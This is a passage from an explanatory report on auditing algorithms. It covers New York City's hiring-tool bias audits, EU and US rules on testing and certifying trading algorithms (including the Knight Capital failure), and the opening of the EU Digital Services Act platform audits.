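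Some tools give every applicant a score and let the employer choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The median may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, so the audit would report no difference. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, then 18 percent of men and 2 percent of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.11. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised the measure for this kind of failure before enforcement began. They also found the city's earlier proposal, comparing average scores, unreliable. They worked at Holistic AI, which sells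 bias audits, so they were not criticising the measure to avoid using it.

### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations don't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample but would be useless. Conversely, a test of a skill the job requires may produce a low ratio because fewer applicants from one group have had the training. One commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that nobody can judge bias without asking whether the scores are valid. A New York City bias audit measures only the gap, while the Upstart monitor also asked about business need and fairer alternatives.

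The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so employers need not test for effects on older, disabled or pregnant applicants. In 2023, the EEOC settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that rejected all older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit would not have tested for age bias.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules do not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, including the people who act on the tool's output. The auditor also has to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect beyond the required minimum and how to interpret that evidence.

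### Who may audit, and with what data

The city's rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The rule disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, works for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors and requires no qualification. The rule doesn't mention the audit fee, which the client normally pays.

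Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working under the law between July 2023 and January 2024. They had sent 42 invitations, and some of the auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews may not represent the whole field. The participants disagreed about what an auditor is. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that someone else had audited properly. A few thought that an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling some other services to their clients. Others said that working closely with a client had led to better data and a better audit. According to the interviews, some employers had their early audits done in-house, reasoning that a different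 department counted as independent. The rule's ban on employment relationships seems to prohibit this.

The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. The rule allows three sources:

- the employer's own records;
- records pooled from several employers that use the same tool, if the employer contributed its own or has never used the tool before;
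- test data, if there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit.

The city has not defined "statistically significant" and requires only that test data come with an explanation of its source. Nobody may infer applicants' sex or race, whether from their names or with software.

Pooling makes sense for a small employer with few applicants. But the employers in a pool don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, and they may use different cut-offs. A bank that contributes 500 records to a pool of 100,000 from retailers and airlines can post the pooled results, even though they reveal almost nothing about the bank.

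Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to find every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. In some of the test data, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so those audits did not measure how the tool scores applicants. In other cases, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

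They also found several employers that appeared to have posted results from the same analysis without saying so. DCI Consulting Group did all of these audits, and all but one covered tools from the vendor HireVue. The employers may have pooled their data, which would make the overlap legal, but a reader could easily mistake one piece of evidence for several.

Even when real records existed, auditors struggled to get them. The law puts its duties on employers, but the vendor often has the data and may consider it confidential. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance contained so little about sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". Some auditors said that guessing race or sex from names continued despite the ban. One client that had no gender records assumed an even split between men and women because the national population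 is about evenly split.

### Missing answers about race and sex

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants were left out for this reason, and in several audits more applicants were left out than included.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group could have had. If *x* applicants are missing, the lowest rate assumes that all of them belonged to the group and none advanced, and the highest assumes that all of them belonged to it and advanced:

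lowest rate = selected / (applicants + *x*)

highest rate = (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. Both rates are 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 1.00. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 of 200, or 22.5 percent, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 50 were women the tool advanced, the women's rate would be 47.5 percent, well above the men's.

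Under these extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. Even that is high enough that a ratio of 0.90 should not reassure anyone if the audit has many missing applicants.

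Some auditors and vendors still found the audits reassuring. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

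### How many employers posted audits

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

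| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers such as warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent by email. The audits were also hard to find. Some employers put them in a website footer and others in a careers FAQ, and the students often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages.

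These figures are not a compliance rate, because an employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use no hiring tool, or may use one it considers outside the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

Reports were still scarce a year later. Gerchick and colleagues found them from 31 organisations, including a few vendors, and from only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but they found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, which made it harder to compare years.

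### Enforcement by the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, which people can make through its 311 telephone hotline. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools, 75 percent never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

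The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. The figure counts potential violations, so it does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. All 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already posted audits, so the sample excluded any employer that used a covered tool but posted nothing.

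The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look into why so few people complained, to set up a process to find violators without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which would benefit commercially from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

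The department has since become much more aggressive in other areas. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over around the start of 2026, and in September he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That month the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), the law firm's review of Levine's first ten months, advises companies to list their hiring tools and mentions Local Law 144, but describes no case brought under that law.

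### Why so few audits?

The count was low in 2023 partly because of delays, as the law and most of the auditors were new, but delays can't explain why it was still low at the end of 2024.

Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them probably explains more. Wright and colleagues worked with Consumer Reports to contact the employers in their study. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition, and several said the resulting definition was too open to interpretation. An employer can leave the law's scope without changing its software, by writing in its hiring policy that recruiters give more weight to something other than the software's output. The city would have to look inside the company to find out whether recruiters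 follow the policy.

Audits are scarce partly because some employers have avoided using hiring tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city had not penalised anyone.

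Employers whose covered tools get bad audit results have a reason not to post them. If they post a ratio of 0.67, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it in a discrimination suit, which may cost far more than the city's fine. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in 2025, but federal discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.80, though they could not find out why.

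They saw another hint of selective publication in the results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in their 13 distinct reports were below 0.80, while auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. The two findings are closer than they look because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations), so even a small share of low ratios can put at least one in many audits. Still, many employers were evidently willing to post a low figure, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

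Because enforcement was weak, an employer that misread the definition or hid a bad audit ran almost no risk of hearing from the city. Better enforcement alone would not have solved the problem of scope, because an inspector who finds no audit on a company's website must still establish how the company weighs the tool's output before the city can penalise a violation. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend that such laws cover any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a public register of audits, which would at least show whose audit had lapsed.

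### The audit practice that formed anyway

The law did create work for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors in the published reports, and some did more than the law requires. Lam and colleagues have published audits under the law, and their paper *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets criteria for the company's governance and risk assessment as well as the impact ratios. One organisation told Groves and colleagues that it followed ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard.

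Some auditors also saw changes at their clients. An audit could give a company its first single document describing its hiring system, and one auditor thought it helped other staff feel entitled to a say in how the company used AI. Clients who insisted that they could not be biased because they did not collect data on race or sex had to consider whether they were. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, think the law is most likely to help by making employers stop, measure and discuss whether they need the tools.

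Groves and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Two of their interviewees said that advising companies on responsible AI use was more lucrative than auditing them, and Groves and colleagues found that this advice was in many cases becoming the main activity under the law. The growth of the business is therefore not good evidence that the audits work. Nobody knows whether hiring in the city has become less discriminatory. The published ratios aren't enough to tell, because the employers who publish them are a small, self-selected group, and the audits contain no comparable figures for applicants screened by people without a tool.

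Illinois targets discrimination more directly. Since 1 January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation there for an employer to use AI in hiring and other employment decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This applies regardless of what the employer posts on its website.

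## What must trading firms certify about their algorithms?

A trading algorithm chooses when to buy or sell, how much and at what price, and sends the order to an exchange. It can send more than a thousand orders in a second, so nobody can approve each one. A person can often step in before a decision based on a credit score or candidate ranking takes effect, but a trade commits the firm's money as soon as the exchange matches the order. This makes trading algorithms the closest to AI agents among the systems that already have rules on testing and sign-off.

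When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted its main rule on the subject, it calculated how fast a mistake could grow (SEC, 2010). If a faulty algorithm placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at 20 dollars, and the staff took two minutes to notice, it would have placed 120,000 orders worth 720 million dollars.

Regulators in Europe and the US rely on two protections, hard limits and sign-offs. A hard limit is a software check that automatically blocks an order, whatever caused it. A sign-off makes a named person responsible for the firm's controls. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital had the sign-off but lacked the limits it needed, and it lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes of unintended trading.

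### Testing before release

The European rule is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 because it belongs to a series of regulatory technical standards. It has applied since 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

Before a firm releases or substantially updates an algorithm that sends orders, a person chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm's testing methods must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, obeys the exchange's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress.

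Two kinds of test support this. In conformance testing, the firm checks that the algorithm interacts as intended with the exchange's software for matching buyers and sellers, and that it correctly processes the data the exchange sends back. This does not test whether the algorithm's trading strategy is good.

In simulation testing, the firm tests the strategy by running the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems, for instance on prices replayed from a day when the market fell sharply. The firm may use a test environment from an exchange or a vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

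Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on how many different securities the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and how many exchanges it may use. The European Commission says these limits should be cautious and the firm should monitor a new algorithm more closely. The idea is that a test environment never fully matches a real market, so the first days of live trading serve as a further test with less money at stake.

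### Limits on a running algorithm

Once the algorithm is live, RTS 6 requires automatic checks on every order before it leaves the firm:

- price collars block orders outside a set price range;
- maximum values and volumes block orders that are unusually large in money or in shares;
- message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends;
- execution throttles count how many times a strategy has run, and disable the system after a set number until a designated employee turns it back on.

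The last two matter most for a runaway algorithm. If a fault makes an algorithm repeat an order for 100 shares at the market price a million times, each order looks normal, and only a check that counts or adds up the orders will stop it. The firm must also set overall risk limits, based partly on its capital, and automatically block orders that could breach them.

Under RTS 6, a firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management department must verify the case, and a designated person must authorise it.

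The trader in charge of the algorithm and someone from risk management or a separate risk control team must also watch the trading as it happens. That team may consist of employees or outsiders. The European Commission treats it as independent if it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. This standard of independence is much weaker than the accountants' one, but a visiting auditor could hardly do a job that requires responding within seconds.

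Finally, the firm needs a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) says that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all or any subset of these orders. Cancelling open orders does not reverse completed trades, so the firm also needs a plan for managing the positions it is left with. It must be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorder in the market.

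### The yearly validation report

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires each firm to assess itself every year. The assessment covers the firm's algorithms, its arrangements for approving them, its emergency plans, and its overall compliance with algorithmic trading law. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems could handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

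Risk management writes up the results in a validation report, with help from staff who have the technical knowledge, and tells the compliance department about any deficiencies. Internal audit then audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies the report identifies. The UK updated the wording of Article 9 in October 2025 but did not change these steps.

Everyone in the chain works for the firm. In the accountants' terms, the validation report is close to a management assertion, and no independent practitioner has to examine it. The report needs an internal audit only if the firm has an internal audit function, so at a small firm it may go straight from the risk managers to the people who approve it. Still, a trading firm's internal auditors have to audit the validation report itself, whereas under the US guidance on credit models, a bank's internal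 auditors mainly check that validation took place.

The criteria are a weaker point. In 2020 the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, examined the self-assessments of firms it supervises and interviewed experts at some of them. Its *Algorithmic trading* (2021) reports that firms disagreed about what counts as one algorithm. Some considered each algorithm a complete strategy, while others built a strategy from several algorithms. A firm in the second group could test each algorithm without ever testing the whole strategy.

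Firms also had different ideas of "disorderly trading". Some tested for it by checking that the exchange processed their messages properly, which is conformance testing. Others pointed to their pre-trade controls. Neither approach shows how an algorithm would react if the market were already in trouble, and the AFM wants firms to test for that explicitly. It also expects exchanges to have their members certify that they have properly tested each algorithm for this. Such a certificate will mean little until the members agree on what they are testing for. By the accountants' standard, these criteria were not yet reliable in 2021.

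### What the FCA found at ten firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has since looked at how ten firms that trade with their own money apply RTS 6. For the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), FCA staff read the firms' latest self-assessments and validation reports, then requested data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these on an internal server, so orders that breached the controls could not leave the firm. Firms also released new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that they examined closely.

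Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, but some left out whole parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing. Some firms had outdated policies or had not recorded who was responsible for each control. Some firms' simulation tests were unsophisticated or covered too few market scenarios. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the product.

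Some firms did more than the rule requires and asked external auditors to review their self-assessments. The FCA considers this good practice and says these reviews often produced recommendations, which the firms then tracked. This is mild evidence that outsiders notice things internal reviewers miss, although firms that volunteer for an outside review are probably more careful than most.

Where it thought it appropriate, the FCA used "attestations" to make sure that firms fixed their problems. An attestation here is a firm's signed commitment to its regulator, with no auditor's opinion on it, which differs from the term's meaning in the accountants' standards. The tool is modest but practical, because a regulator can check fairly easily whether a firm has done a particular thing it promised to do. The FCA did not say how many firms had to give an attestation.

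The ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA does not describe testing the controls itself. The finding on pre-trade controls also may not hold across Europe. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) briefed national regulators on areas where their supervision had diverged, including pre-trade controls. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the briefing draws on a 2024 joint review of those controls, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. Under the briefing, regulators should also check how firms address their use of AI in the existing yearly self-assessment, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

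### The US Market Access Rule

The American rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The SEC expected it to cover about 1,375 brokers. It adopted the rule in November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" in which US markets fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered.

A broker must have pre-trade controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks.

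The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". An outside company may design, build and host the software, as long as the broker can monitor it directly and only the broker can adjust the limits. The company must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks, because the SEC did not want customers to police themselves. A broker may leave certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it must keep reviewing those checks and may not simply accept the customer's attestation that they are in place. It also may not rely on a software vendor's word that a product works, even if the vendor is an exchange.

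At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls are effective and document the review. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the firm carried out the review. No certifying body takes part, so this certificate is also a management assertion.

Some brokers and other commenters asked the SEC to let the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm certify instead of the chief executive. The SEC refused because it wanted the most senior manager to be responsible, and it hoped that having to certify would make business managers and compliance staff talk to each other. Under RTS 6, senior management approves a report on what the firm found, whereas a US chief executive has to state that the controls comply.

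### What happened at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The details below come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The failure involved an automated router called SMARS. SMARS could split a customer's "parent" order to buy, say, 5,000 shares into smaller "child" orders and send them to different markets. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to track the shares bought so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

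Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, and Power Peg could no longer detect when an order had been filled. Knight didn't notice because it didn't retest the unused function.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July Knight began copying the new code to its eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, so that server still had Power Peg and still treated the flag as an instruction to run it.

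The programme began on 1 August. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to SMARS. The technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse because orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

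While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It bought about $3.5 billion worth of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion worth that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other investors got much worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

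### The limits that Knight lacked

Knight's controls against erroneous orders were in the systems that handled orders before they reached SMARS, and the 212 orders that entered SMARS were valid. Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS, such as comparing them with the orders that had entered.

SMARS did have a price cap, which stopped it from trading more than 9.5 percent away from the market price. The cap did not apply to these orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

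The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a limit of 2 million dollars. Knight's total unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened, but the screen did not display the limits, could not block orders and gave no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

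Knight had no procedure for deciding when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A kill function like the one RTS 6 now requires would have helped only if someone had been ready to use it. An execution throttle would have disabled the router even if no one understood the problem.

### Why the reviews missed the danger

Knight had reviewed its controls before July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the Market Access Rule, and again afterwards. In the first review, the compliance department, business managers and technology staff listed the existing controls and mostly confirmed that they worked as intended. They concluded that Knight complied with the rule. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen could not stop an order.

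No review before July 2012 could have found the server that the technician missed. But a reviewer could have noticed that nobody double-checked new code, that nothing compared the router's output with its input, and that the capital limits were not connected to the orders. An inventory of existing controls does not show which ones are missing, so an outside auditor who tested every control on Knight's list might well have issued a favourable report.

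The later reviews had the same weakness and others. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The document describing the controls was incomplete from the start. An early version omitted a trading group responsible for much of Knight's volume, and reviewers had to spend much of their time correcting the description before they could assess the controls.

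Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. It responded by limiting the hours of the system involved, making it stop quoting prices after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. These steps made the same accident less likely, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. When it announced the case, the SEC (2013) quoted its official Daniel Hawke as saying that brokers must look at each component of each system and "ask themselves what would happen if the component malfunctions".

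### The certificate and its missing words

Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The certificate was based on an internal report that included sub-certifications from eight senior employees. The SEC found it defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, while the rule requires a statement that the controls and procedures do comply.

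The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. The wording closely resembles that of a separate yearly certificate that brokers give the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. Under FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, the chief executive certifies only that the firm "has in place processes" to maintain and test its compliance policies. The SEC had allowed brokers to combine the two certificates in one document if it contained the substance of both, so it would have been easy to copy the weaker wording. The SEC did not say in its order whether this happened.

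The correct wording probably would not have prevented the loss. The chief executive thought he was certifying that the controls complied, and all eight employees who signed sub-certifications believed that they did, so Knight would have had a false certificate instead of an inadequate one. The sub-certifications added very little evidence because all nine signatures relied on the same reviews.

In the SEC's first case under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its trading loss.

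### The consultant that the SEC required

As part of the settlement, Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, its limits and its plans for incidents. Knight chose and paid the consultant, but SEC staff could object to the choice, and Knight could not dismiss the consultant without their approval. The consultant had access to Knight's files and staff, and had to deliver the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, so Knight had no chance to soften it first. For two years after the work ended, the consultant could not take other business from Knight.

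Knight could propose an alternative to a recommendation it considered impractical, but if it and the consultant did not agree, Knight had to accept the consultant's version. The monitor that examined Upstart's credit model could not impose its recommendations, and Upstart rejected the most important one.

After Knight made the changes, the consultant had to certify in writing that the controls were reasonably designed to manage the risks of trading. Within another 180 days, the consultant had to examine how Knight was applying and auditing the new controls and give an opinion on them. This comes closest to an attestation of anything in the EU and US rules on trading algorithms described here, because an outsider with good access to the evidence signs a conclusion measured against a legal standard. However, the consultant was partly judging changes it had recommended. The bigger limitation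 is that the SEC ordered the review for one firm, after the damage. Brokers that have not had such a failure need only their own yearly review and their chief executive's signature.

### A chief executive who signed without asking

The SEC first charged a chief executive with violating the certification requirement in December 2016 (SEC, 2016). The executive, Paul Davis, ran Wilson-Davis, a small broker in Utah whose traders used the firm's money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (2016) found that he had signed the yearly certificates for 2012, 2013 and 2014 without being familiar with the rule or knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it. He also had not made reasonable inquiries about the yearly review, and the firm had done almost no review.

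Wilson-Davis's manual stated that the firm had controls to block orders that were erroneous or exceeded its capital limits, but it had none that could block such orders from its own traders. Traders received an alert when a single order exceeded 9,999 shares, but they could ignore it. An assistant to the head trader signed a yearly checklist that included tests of these controls, without having tested anything.

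Davis's certificates, like Knight's, referred to "processes". The SEC had explained in the Knight case why referring to processes was not enough before Davis signed his last certificate in 2014. Davis paid 25,000 dollars. The head trader, Byron Barkley, paid a 50,000-dollar penalty and gave up some profits. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In another case, a large firm paid $12.5 million for failings that included its review of the controls and its chief executive's certification (Lofchie, *SEC settles charges with firm for market access rule violations*).

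### Hard limits and signatures

A hard limit would have helped Knight even though nobody understood the fault. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of almost 150 million dollars a minute. At that pace, an automatic block at 100 million dollars would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds, and the loss would have been about 7 million dollars if it had stayed in proportion to the positions. Knight might have needed a higher limit for its normal business, but even a billion-dollar limit would have stopped the trading within seven minutes.

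Limits work well for trading partly because every order has a price and a size, so a firm can easily total its orders. Some of an AI agent's actions can be measured the same way. A company could cap the total that its invoice agent pays in an hour, or block a second payment on the same purchase order. Given what happened at Knight, it should check the payments that leave the agent as well as the invoices that reach it. To follow the American rule, it should also prevent the agent and its vendor from raising the cap. Limits are much harder to write for an agent that edits customer records, because a wrong edit may look just like a correct one, and there is no total to compare with a threshold.

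Limits also don't prevent harm that stays below them. An algorithm can manipulate a market with small orders at ordinary prices, so RTS 6 requires a separate surveillance system to look for manipulation. And a limit is useful only if someone has set it at a sensible level and connected it. Knight had a 2-million-dollar limit, but it didn't stop the firm's orders.

If Knight's chief executive had been asked to certify something more specific, for example that the system would automatically block orders once the firm's exposure reached a stated amount, the staff preparing the certificate would have had to look for that control, and it did not exist. A general statement that controls comply is much easier to sign without checking.

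There is little evidence on whether such certificates make firms safer. The signature at Knight was sincere but wrong, and the one at Wilson-Davis meant almost nothing. But enforcement cases only involve firms where something failed. The SEC would have had no reason to write an order about a chief executive who refused to sign until someone had connected the limits.

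## What have yearly audits of online platforms' algorithms shown?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, including its rules on advertising, content moderation and recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. The auditor must sign a conclusion at the level that accountants call reasonable assurance, whereas a US broker's chief executive certifies the firm's own controls.

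Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and a third round was coming out in early December 2026. The auditors have found many breaches of specific duties, such as the duty to tell users about moderation decisions on time. They have found out much less about how the algorithms affect people, partly because many auditors give no conclusion on duties that a regulator is investigating.

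### Who may audit, and what they may see

Article 37 of the act requires the audits, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but it must first check the auditor's independence, expertise and ethics. It may hire several firms together. Each firm must be independent, but they can combine their expertise to meet the requirement, so an accounting firm can bring in specialists in algorithms. The Commission tells platforms to check whether an auditor has sold them related services, such as software maintenance or an internal check of their compliance with the act. A platform's financial auditor may still do the work.

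Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, its past measurements and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then provide access to all necessary data, staff, premises, IT systems and test environments, and it may not influence the choice of tests. Under these rules, auditors are entitled to far better access than New York's hiring-tool auditors had.

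### Audit risk

The auditor begins by estimating the audit risk, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It has three components:

- inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks a rule because of what the service or the duty is like (a personalised video feed popular with teenagers has more of it than a hotel-booking site);
- control risk is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to prevent or correct an error in time;
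- detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses the error too.

The auditor can only estimate the first two, but can lower the detection risk by testing more. Auditing textbooks often write the relationship as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether switching off personalisation stops a platform from using someone's viewing history. The auditor puts the inherent risk at 50 percent and the control risk at 40 percent. To keep the audit risk at 5 percent, the detection risk can be at most 25 percent, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the platform's controls turn out to be poor and the control risk is 80 percent, the detection risk must fall to 12.5 percent, and the auditor needs more or better tests. The regulation contains neither the formula nor any percentages, and auditors use their judgement to estimate the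 risks.

A platform might also supply a test environment that differs from its live service. Under the regulation, an error in that environment counts as a misstatement, just as an error in a document does, so the auditor has to account for it when assessing detection risk.

### When the auditor must test the algorithm

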